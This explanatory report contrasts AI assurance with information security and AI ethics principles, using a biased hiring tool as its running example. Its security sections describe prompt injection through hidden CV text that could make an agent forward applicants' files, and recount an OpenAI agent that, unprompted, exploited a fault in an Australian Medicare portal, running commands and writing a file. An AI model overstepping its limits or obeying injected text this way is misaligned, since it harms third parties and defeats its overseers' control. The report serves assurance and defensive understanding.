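# How AI assurance differs from information security and from AI ethics principles

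## What do information security, AI ethics principles and AI assurance each set out to do?

Organisations that build, buy or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems use information security, AI ethics principles and AI assurance. Information security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. AI ethics principles are published statements of the values AI should respect, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, with evidence that others can check.

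An organisation can do well at one of these and badly at another. Suppose a company uses a system to rank job applicants. Its engineers encrypt the applicants' files, limit who can log in and record every change to the model. On its website, the company promises to treat all candidates fairly. But the system rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and nobody at the company knows because nobody has compared the rejection rates. No intruder got in, the model runs as its developers left it, and the promise may be sincere, but nobody at the company has the job of comparing those rates and reporting the result.

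The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) contains a similar invented example. A growing company has built a system to sift job candidates and brings in an outside auditor. The auditor agrees the scope with company staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures which candidates pass the sift. The auditor finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area. This may amount to bias, because home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

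### Aims, objects and outputs

In the *INFOSEC* entry of its security glossary, which follows federal law, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines information security as the protection of information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. When the hiring tool marks women down, the harm falls outside this definition because authorised staff are using an authorised system for its intended purpose.

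Ethics principles include the goal that the tool misses. The UK government, for example, lists fairness among its five principles for AI, and describes the principles as the "what" and assurance methods and technical standards as the "how". A company that adopts the fairness principle still has to decide how large a gap between men's and women's rejection rates it would consider unfair, and then find out whether a gap that large exists.

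*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) describes assurance as supplying reliable information about whether organisations meet the criteria set by regulation, standards and statements of principle. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then an advisory body to the UK government, published the paper.

| | Information security | AI ethics principles | AI assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
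| Aim | Keep information and systems confidential, intact and available | State which values AI should respect | Establish whether a claim about an AI system holds, and show others why |
| Object of attention | Data, software, networks and access to them | The purposes and conduct of people who build and use AI | A stated claim about a system, its data or the way an organisation runs it |
| Harm in view | Unauthorised access, disclosure, alteration or disruption | Unfair, opaque or unaccountable treatment of people | Reliance on a system that does not deserve it, or rejection of one that does |
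| Who relies on it | System owners, and people whose data they hold | Staff, policymakers and the public | Buyers, managers, regulators and people the system affects |
| Output | A protected system | A statement of values | A justified claim, with its evidence |
| In the hiring example | Applicants' files stay private and nobody tampers with the model | The company promises fair treatment | An auditor reports the rejection rates for women and men |

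The harm listed under assurance depends on CDEI's distinction between trust and trustworthiness. People trust a system when they rely on it, and the system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Recruiters who rely on the biased hiring tool misplace their trust, while those who refuse a sound tool lose any benefit it would have brought, and CDEI counts that loss too. To avoid both errors, someone has to find out whether the system deserves trust and then tell the people who need to know, in a form they can understand, so a fairness test is not enough if the results stay in an engineer's notebook.

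### The working vocabulary

Security staff, ethics boards and auditors share a set of terms but do not always use them in the same way. A control is a technical or organisational measure that an organisation puts in place to change a risk. NIST counts policies, processes and devices as controls, so encryption is a control, and so is a rule that a recruiter must read every rejected application. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), in its glossary entry *Control*, quotes the definition in the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, with a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Much of the work of checking controls is finding out whether a documented control has any effect.

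*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer written for NIST, quotes a definition of a standard as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, which experts settle by consensus and a recognised body approves. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a check covers only what its standard covers. Their example is a coffee pot that meets a standard for the electrical safety of its cord but has a dangerous heating element. Similarly, a hiring tool that meets a security standard can still be biased.

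Most of the remaining terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, publish jointly. Conformity assessment covers any demonstration that something meets specified requirements. In an audit, the auditor gathers information about something and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An attestation is a statement that the requirements have been met, made after such an assessment and a decision on its results. It is meant to convey confidence, but ISO/IEC note that it does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

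Who makes the statement determines what it is called:

- First-party assessment is the provider's own. The vendor of a hiring tool tests the tool and issues a declaration that it meets a standard.
- Second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the thing, such as an employer that examines the tool before buying it. The resulting statement has no special name.
- Third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. The resulting statement is a certification, and it may concern a product, a process, a person or a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews by which an organisation directs one kind of work.

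ISO/IEC class a vendor's internal audit as first-party even when the vendor hires an outside consultant to carry it out, provided the consultant acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control.

Accreditation is the level above certification. An accreditation body examines certifiers and laboratories and formally recognises that they are competent and impartial. In the UK, the national accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). When UKAS accredits a certifier, it vouches for the certifier's ability to do a particular kind of assessment, but it does not assess any hiring tool. Accreditation bodies are at the top of this hierarchy. According to Carnahan and Phelps, they declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, which is a first-party statement, and some are also assessed by their peers.

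People who write about AI often use these terms more loosely than ISO/IEC does. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls an assessment third-party when the assessors are external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that definition, a colleague from another department could qualify, whereas ISO/IEC would call the same work first-party. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) uses the term "contracted second party", although under the ISO/IEC rule a contractor counts as the party it acts for. A buyer who reads "third-party audit" in a vendor's brochure therefore needs to ask who controlled the auditor and who stood to gain from the result.

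### How assurance reached AI

Assurance as a service began in accountancy. Investors cannot inspect a company's books, so an independent accountant examines and reports on them. Other fields, including quality management and cyber security, later adapted the model, and in 2021 CDEI proposed building a similar market of services and standards for AI.

CDEI adopted the five elements that accountants require of an assurance engagement, and they fit the hiring example closely. The first is a relationship between three parties: the company responsible for the tool, the practitioner who examines it, and the user of the findings, who might be a board member or a regulator. The second is a subject matter that can be measured consistently, here the tool's decisions on applicants. The third is suitable criteria, for instance the largest acceptable difference in rejection rates between equally qualified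 women and men. The fourth is evidence that is sufficient in quantity, with enough applicants of each sex, and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. The fifth is a conclusion that the user can act on. The company in the example has a subject matter, and its fairness promise is a rough start on criteria, but it can't offer a conclusion because it has no practitioner and no evidence.

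The UK government's introductory guide of February 2024 brought this approach to a general business audience and tied it to the five principles of the 2023 white paper on AI regulation. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance services: certifying individual professionals, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting assurance firms. Ministers judged the market too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms, and chose to build a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. A consortium for this purpose existed by June 2026. According to the trade association techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the computing institute BCS leads the consortium's work on professionalisation and techUK leads its industry advisory group.

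At the first AI assurance conference held by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Mark Cankett of Deloitte said that finance has had over 200 years to develop consistent approaches, and that its users' needs are far better understood than those of AI assurance users. He also thought that accountants could apply much of their existing framework to AI assurance, including their rules on independence and conflicts of interest. ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) records the discussion.

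### No settled definition

At the same conference, Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, said that AI assurance has no fixed definition. The competing definitions differ in ways that affect what a client can expect to receive.

The UK government defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, uses a definition centred on risk. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes assurance as a process for "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout a system's life cycle, so that the system works to the benefit of its stakeholders. An assessor who finds that the hiring tool rejects too many women, and clearly tells the right people, has finished the job under the UK definition,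 but under MITRE's someone must also bring the risk under control and keep monitoring it.

The practical difference is smaller than the difference in wording. In the UK's own recruitment example, the auditor also helps the developers reduce the bias. That is useful to the company, but because the auditor has then helped change the system, a later reader may want somebody else to check the repaired version. The UK wording is still better for distinguishing assurance from ordinary risk management, because it separates checking from fixing.

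NTIA treats assurance as the result of informational and evaluative practices. This result can give "justified confidence" that a system operates in a trustworthy way and as claimed. An earlier MITRE definition, which NTIA quotes, also referred to justified confidence, so MITRE's usage has changed within a few years.

Sources also disagree about how assurance relates to audit. Kim and colleagues hold that an AI audit looks mainly at outcomes, takes place after deployment and tends to be punitive, while assurance covers both outcomes and the processes behind them, runs through the whole life cycle and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance. The ISO/IEC vocabulary doesn't support such a sharp split, since it lists processes and management systems among the things people audit. NTIA reserves the word "audit" for independent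 evaluations, whatever they examine.

Businesses' terms vary too. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), a study commissioned by the UK government, surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries. When asked which term they preferred for the processes that ensure AI works and is used as intended, 10 per cent chose "AI assurance" and 30 per cent chose "AI governance". Half said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" differ in meaning. One interviewee at a bank found "AI assurance" too vague and preferred "AI risk management". The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, usually says "conformity assessment", as one of its managers told the ICAEW conference. Much assurance work therefore goes by other names, and some services sold as assurance may lack the evidence that the definitions require.

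### Two older security terms

Security specialists used the word "assurance" in two senses long before anyone applied it to AI. One is "information assurance", which NIST's entry *information assurance (IA)* defines as the measures that defend information and systems by ensuring availability, integrity, authentication, confidentiality and non-repudiation (nobody can later deny having sent or received something). The term is nearly a synonym for "information security", and the US Department of Defense has since replaced it with "cybersecurity".

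Several definitions in NIST's *Security Assurance* entry describe security assurance as grounds for confidence that the intended security controls are effective. This differs from information assurance in the older sense, which a company can have by installing every measure on its list, even if no one has tested whether the measures work.

AI assurance resembles this second sense. One NIST definition, adapted from an international standard on systems and software assurance, treats assurance as whatever gives people "justified confidence" in a claim about security or privacy, whether the claim already holds or is meant to hold later. NTIA uses the same phrase about AI and traces it to the same family of software standards. If the claim is about fairness instead of security, the definition describes a bias audit. Assurance is an activity that people can apply to security or to ethics, and it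 has no list of values of its own. For example, Ward and colleagues at MITRE sorted 66 specific assurance needs into 11 categories, with "secure" as one category beside "equitable", "private" and "interpretable". They took their starting list from an earlier analysis of published AI principles and from NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

However, an assessor's other findings also depend on security. The UK government calls safe and secure data and systems a baseline requirement of AI assurance. If an intruder or a careless employee alters the hiring tool after the auditor has measured its rejection rates, the auditor's report no longer describes the system the company runs.

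## How does information security gather its evidence, and what changes when the system is an AI model?

The company's security staff are responsible for keeping the hiring tool as the auditor found it. They list what needs protecting, work out who might attack it and how, choose and test controls, then repair and retest any that fail. Engineers developed this cycle for ordinary software. Most of it applies unchanged to an AI system, which also runs on servers, has users and stores files, but it fits the model itself less well.

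### The security cycle

For the hiring tool, the list of assets would include the applicants' files, the model's training data, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the rankings it produces, and the accounts that staff and other programs use to access all of these. Accounts are easy to forget, but one that lets the tool read every file in the personnel system is more valuable to a thief than any single file.

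The next step is threat modelling. The team draws a diagram of how data travels from the applicant's upload to the recruiter's screen, and marks each trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from someone the company doesn't control into a system it does. At each boundary the team asks what an attacker could do. A common checklist is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). At the upload form, for instance, a file might carry malware, an applicant might open someone else's file, or a flood of uploads might stop the service on the closing date. The team ranks the threats by likelihood and damage, because no company has the resources to address them all.

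The team picks controls for each threat it decides to treat. Controls can prevent an attack (a permission check on every file), detect it (an alert when one account opens hundreds of files in an hour) or limit the damage (backups). The company may also accept a threat, insure against it or remove the feature that creates it.

A tester then tries to get past the controls. Suppose she logs in as an applicant and notices that the web address of her file ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042 and another applicant's CV opens, although the design document specifies a permission check on every request. The developers find where the check is missing in the code and add it. The tester tries the same address again, and several variations, and if every attempt fails, the company has evidence that the control now works.

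### Penetration tests, SOC 2 reports and Common Criteria

What the tester did with the web address is a small part of a penetration test, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The owner and testers agree beforehand on the targets, the dates and any forbidden methods. The testers look for weaknesses, exploit them as far as the agreement allows, and write a report that explains each one, how serious it is, and how to reproduce and fix it.

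A successful break-in is strong evidence that a system is vulnerable, since the owner's staff can repeat it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the testers had perhaps two weeks and a fixed list of targets, and a real intruder has neither limit. A buyer who receives a clean report should check its scope first. If the testers examined the vendor's website but not the hiring tool, the report provides no evidence about the tool.

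A customer who hands over applicants' files also wants to know what the vendor does during the rest of the year. Many vendors provide a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others.

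In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often three months to a year. For example, a vendor may have a rule that it closes a departing employee's account within one working day. For Type 1, the accountant reads the procedure and confirms that the vendor has put it in place. For Type 2, the accountant samples people who left during the period and compares each person's last day with the date their account closed. If three of the 25 accounts sampled stayed open for weeks, the report lists them as exceptions, and the accountant decides whether they are serious enough to qualify the opinion.

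For SOC 2, an accountant issues an opinion rather than a certificate, though vendors sometimes advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The vendor writes the description of the system that the opinion covers. If another company hosts the AI model, the vendor can leave that company's controls out of the description, and a customer who reads only the opinion page may not notice.

A Common Criteria evaluation assesses a product, such as a firewall or a smart card. Governments developed the scheme in the 1990s so that a product tested in one country would not need retesting in another. The developer writes a document, called a security target, describing which threats the product resists, in what setting and by what means. A licensed laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

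The scheme has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, the laboratory checks that the product's functions behave as its documents describe. At EAL4, about the highest level that makers of ordinary commercial products usually seek, the evaluators also study the design and some of the source code, and search for vulnerabilities themselves. EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that it resists more attacks, and a product with a narrow security target can reach a high level while protecting very little.

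Evaluation is slow and expensive. The UK government's roadmap for third-party assurance cites a 2021 survey by the research company Qualtrics, in which evaluation took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because it cost too much. A developer who updates a model every few weeks would have replaced the evaluated version long before the certificate arrived. Ministers had a similar worry about certifying AI assurance methods, since a certificate is static and the methods are still changing.

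### Does security certification reduce harm?

These documents contain evidence about controls, but there is little evidence on whether people who deal with certified companies suffer less harm. The best-known figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed scheme based on five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, prompt software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims.

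That figure comes from comparing organisations that chose to adopt the controls with others that didn't, and the two groups probably differed beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that well-run firms make 4 claims a year for every 1,000 policies, badly run firms make 50, and only well-run firms seek the certificate. The certified group would then make 92 per cent fewer claims even if certification changed nothing. Real firms don't divide so neatly, and the five controls do block common attacks, so part of the gap is probably real, but we can't tell how much from this figure.

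Insurance claims may also undercount incidents at certified firms. Small British organisations can receive a cyber policy with their certificate, and a firm that hardly remembers having a policy may not claim on it. A fairer comparison would match firms on size, industry and past claims. Better still, the government could offer free certification to a random half of the firms that ask for it and follow both groups.

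Researchers studying ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management systems, have mostly looked at companies' financial performance. They compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones, tracking profits, sales or productivity over several years. Some studies find gains and others find no effect. Matching removes differences that show up in company accounts, such as size, but good managers may be the reason for both the certificate and the profits.

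Profit is a poor measure of harm to the people whose data a company holds. The number of breaches would be a better measure, but companies with good monitoring discover more of their own breaches and so could look worse. A buyer can treat either certificate as a sign that a supplier takes basic precautions, but has no sound basis for saying by what percentage the risk is reduced.

### Attacks on a learned model

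An attacker can change what a model does through the data it receives, even if the hiring tool's servers are secure. NIST maintains the main reference on such attacks. The current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and co-authors, 2026), is a draft issued on 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the life-cycle stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's recent documents use "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence".

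A bulletin from NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions with tools as well as producing answers, and announces a new index of attacks on them. For the hiring tool, four attacks matter most:

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | A way to add or alter training data | Someone plants fake records, so that the model learns to favour CVs that name one college |
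| Evasion | Use | The ability to submit an input | An applicant pads a CV with keywords in white text, which the model reads and the recruiter can't see |
| Model theft | Use | Many queries, or access to the stored weights | A rival submits thousands of invented CVs and trains a copy of the model on the scores |
| Prompt injection | Use | A way to place text where a language model will read it | A CV contains a hidden instruction to rank this applicant first |

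STRIDE still covers these. Poisoning is a form of tampering, for example, and model theft is a form of information disclosure. But the team has to draw the trust boundaries in different places. Ordinary software treats a CV as data to store and display. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text and may act on a sentence in either, so every document the model reads crosses a trust boundary.

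Database programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a form field. They largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models don't separate the two as firmly. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, which makes prompt injection harder but doesn't rule it out.

The possible damage depends on what the model can do. If the tool only ranks applicants, an instruction hidden in a CV as white text can at worst distort the ranking. If the tool is an agent that can open files and send email, an attacker could use the same method to make it forward other applicants' CVs to a stranger. The attacker would need no password, because the agent already has access to the files and email.

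### Why a learned weakness is hard to patch

When the tester opened file 1042, the developers could locate the missing check and add it, which stopped the attack on every updated copy of the software. A model's weakness usually arises from many weights acting together rather than from a single identifiable place, and the same weights also produce the behaviour the developers want to keep.

Developers can train the model further on examples of the attack, paired with the right response. The attack then tends to succeed less often, though a reworded version may still work. The extra training can also change the model's behaviour in other cases. In the hiring example, training the model to ignore hidden instructions might change the scores of honest applicants, and the auditor would then have to measure the results for women and men again. Poisoning can be even harder to fix, since the developers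 may have to find the planted records and retrain the model from scratch without them.

Most companies that use a model rent it from a supplier and can't retrain it, so they put controls around it instead. They can strip invisible text from CVs before the model reads them, block the agent from sending email, or require a recruiter's approval before any file leaves the system. Developers can test and patch these controls like any other software. The controls limit what a fooled model can do, but they don't make the model itself harder to fool.

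### Severity scores and disclosure

Security teams track software faults in a shared catalogue. Each listed fault has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and often a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the fault, such as whether the attack works over the internet and whether it requires a password, and on how much it would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability.

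Theft of applicants' files through prompt injection fits this scheme reasonably well, but the tool's bias against women doesn't. Nobody has read, altered or blocked anything without permission, so an assessor would enter "none" for all three kinds of damage, and the formula would return zero. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous medical advice would also score zero. A company that decides what to repair by CVSS score alone would never fix either problem.

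Even for attacks that fit, the score describes the attack's difficulty in general terms and does not include a success rate. An attack on a model may work once in five attempts or once in five thousand, and that difference can matter more than any factor in the formula.

The usual procedure for disclosing security faults assumes that the maker will repair them. A researcher who finds a fault tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once users have had time to install it. Many researchers allow about 90 days. When the fault is a phrase that makes an AI model misbehave, the maker may have no complete repair to offer, so delaying publication helps less. The phrase may also work on models from several companies, so there is no single maker to tell. The maker may also fail to reproduce the fault, because the model's answers vary between attempts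 or because the company has since updated the model.

### Red teaming compared with penetration testing

Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, is the closest thing to a penetration test for a model. Both kinds of tester think like an attacker and agree a scope in advance, but a red team's success is harder to establish. When another applicant's CV opened on the penetration tester's screen, nobody could dispute that she had broken in. Deciding whether a model's answer is harmful takes judgement, so a red team needs written rules for scoring answers and sometimes a specialist to apply them, perhaps an employment lawyer for the hiring tool.

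Red teams also look for harm that requires no attacker. For example, a tester may pose as an ordinary recruiter and ask the hiring tool which candidates would "fit in". If the tool screens out older applicants, the red team has found a serious failure that a penetration tester would have had no reason to look for.

Repetition matters more when testing a model than when testing conventional software. A missing permission check fails the same way each time, so one attempt normally shows whether the flaw exists. Suppose instead that an attack on a model succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts. Someone who tries it 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. A red team that tried it only twice would most likely have reported nothing. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, which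 makes red teaming similar to the statistical tests used in assurance.

Testing an AI agent combines red teaming with penetration testing. A tester plants an instruction in a CV, as a red team would, and then checks whether the agent has sent a file to an outside address, as a penetration tester would. If a company buys the two services separately, one supplier may test the model with its tools switched off while the other tests the tools without the model.

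### Security guidance written for AI

ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a baseline of security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a UK government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Several restate ordinary security practice, such as tracking assets and securing the supply chain. Others address problems specific to AI, such as by requiring developers to document their data, models and prompts, and operators to monitor how the system behaves in use. EN 304 223 is separate from the draft European cybersecurity standard meant to support the EU AI Act. In 2025 the UK government counted AI cybersecurity among the newest areas of standardisation and noted that many standards for testing and assuring AI were not yet widely used.

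NIST's equivalent, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is still a preliminary draft, published in December 2025. It adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and covers three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first covers protecting a system like the hiring tool. The third is relevant even to a company that uses no AI, because its attackers may use it.

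Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft that year. It held three online working sessions in April and May. The project has since been renamed the *Cyber SI Profile*, and in mid-November its NIST page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". For now a company can use the preliminary draft to organise its own work, but a vendor that claims to comply with the profile would be referring to a text that NIST expects to change.

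NIST has a related project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of hundreds of security and privacy controls, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST scheduled an update on the overlays for a workshop on 14 January 2026. An overlay would be more useful to an auditor than the profile because it names specific controls that the auditor can test.

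### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's incident report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers had spent five months getting into employees' computers. In June, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a version that carried malware. Binance noticed, gave him a new computer and changed his login details, but by then the attackers had learned what he worked on and with whom.

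In September, someone posing as a project director at a non-existent company approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies the accusation.

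Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy software, and says, "None of it required a model." He also recommends conventional remedies. He says engineers should run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards. Employers should announce in advance that they won't punish anyone who reports an infection picked up while job hunting, because fear of punishment gives employees a reason to keep quiet.

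Segal's reading seems right on the published facts. The attackers wanted money, they entered without permission, and the AI tool was one more asset with access to other machines. A threat model that listed the tool and its permissions would have covered this step without a new theory of AI. The June episode also shows a limit of the "fix and retest" part of the cycle, because the attackers still had what they had learned after Binance closed the route they had used.

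### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June 2026, Australian time, without being told to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

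The agent got in through an ordinary software fault. OpenAI's security team later explained that the server ran commands that the agent submitted through the portal's public reporting page without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

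For Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, this was clearly a breach. NIST's definition of information security covers unauthorised access whatever the motive, and a good penetration test might have found the same fault first. OpenAI's position is stranger because no intruder had entered its systems and no one had hijacked the agent, so defences built to keep attackers out did not apply. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

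The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA later named such events "SI control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any adversary directed, and those actions compromise the operator's limits or security measures. Based on the published account, the Medicare breach appears to qualify, but the Binance theft doesn't, because attackers directed it.

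The document lists ten voluntary practices and builds on NIST's existing guidance for handling security incidents. Some, such as preserving evidence, carry over directly. Others are written for dangers that come from the developer's own agents. Developers should monitor these agents for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the government's October advice as its most detailed on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models.

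Detection and notification were both slow in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. It wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Agency staff opened the message about 36 hours later and handled it like a researcher's report, first checking whether the fault was real. They confirmed it on 15 September. A report of a break-in would normally lead staff to ask what the intruder took. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

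## What do AI ethics principles settle, and what do they leave open?

Services Australia could call the Medicare incident a breach because its staff already had a definition of unauthorised access to measure it against. The women the hiring tool rejects need a similar standard, and people usually look for one in AI ethics principles.

### Three public frameworks

Governments first agreed on AI principles through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, along with advice to governments on matters such as research funding. It isn't legally binding, but according to *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's note on the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions now endorse it, including the European Union. The revision added a provision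 that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. It also added wording on misinformation and environmental sustainability.

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The following year, the group turned them into a questionnaire that development teams complete about their own systems. For fairness, for example, a team records whether it considered several definitions before choosing one, whether it consulted the people affected, and whether it measures the result. The questionnaire has no pass mark, and ISO/IEC's term for this kind of self-assessment is first-party assessment.

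The UK government left existing regulators to apply its five principles in their own fields, without a new law.

| Concern | OECD | EU expert group | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment | Part of human rights and democratic values | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness |
| Openness | Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
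| Safety and security | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safety, security and robustness |
| Answering for results | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability and governance |
| Challenging a result | Part of transparency | Part of accountability | Contestability and redress |
| Privacy | Part of human rights and democratic values | Privacy and data governance | No separate principle |
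| Human control | Part of human rights and democratic values | Human agency and oversight | No separate principle |
| Society and environment | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate principle |

A hiring tool that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men falls short of all three frameworks. None of them specifies how large a gap is acceptable or who decides which applicants are qualified. The OECD also calls on developers and operators to give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it. That may help a rejected applicant more than the fairness principle itself, since she can't complain about a gap without some way to see it.

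### How far the principles agree

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether guidelines from around the world were converging. No database of such documents existed, so they searched four web pages that collect links to guidelines, followed up Google results for six phrases such as "AI principles", and checked the references of the documents they found. By the end of the search on 23 April 2019, they had 84 documents. One researcher applied 3,457 labels to the relevant passages, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these under 11 principles.

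No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six principles each appeared in fewer than half, and solidarity appeared in the fewest, 6.

These counts overstate the agreement because each heading covers so much. A document counted towards justice and fairness if it discussed bias, accessibility, diversity or the right to appeal. Non-maleficence included security, safety and bodily integrity.

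Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principle differed widely in what they meant by it. On transparency, some publishers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose the system's limitations or who had invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. On responsibility, the documents named developers, designers, institutions or whole industries as accountable for harm. Some recommendations also conflict. For example, a developer may need to collect larger and more diverse data to reduce bias, but another principle would give people more control over their data.

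The sample is biased by language and region. The researchers read only documents in five European languages, and 34 of the 84 documents came from the United States or the United Kingdom. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. The search also ended just before the OECD adopted its principles, so the figures describe the field as it was in early 2019.

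### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Several reviewers have noticed that AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The EU expert group derived its seven requirements from a similar four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Despite the resemblance, Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that principles probably won't guide AI developers the way they have guided doctors, because AI development lacks four things that help principles work in medicine.

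- **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning an obligation to put the patient's interests first. The developers of the hiring tool work for a company whose main duty is to its shareholders, and the applicant isn't even their customer.
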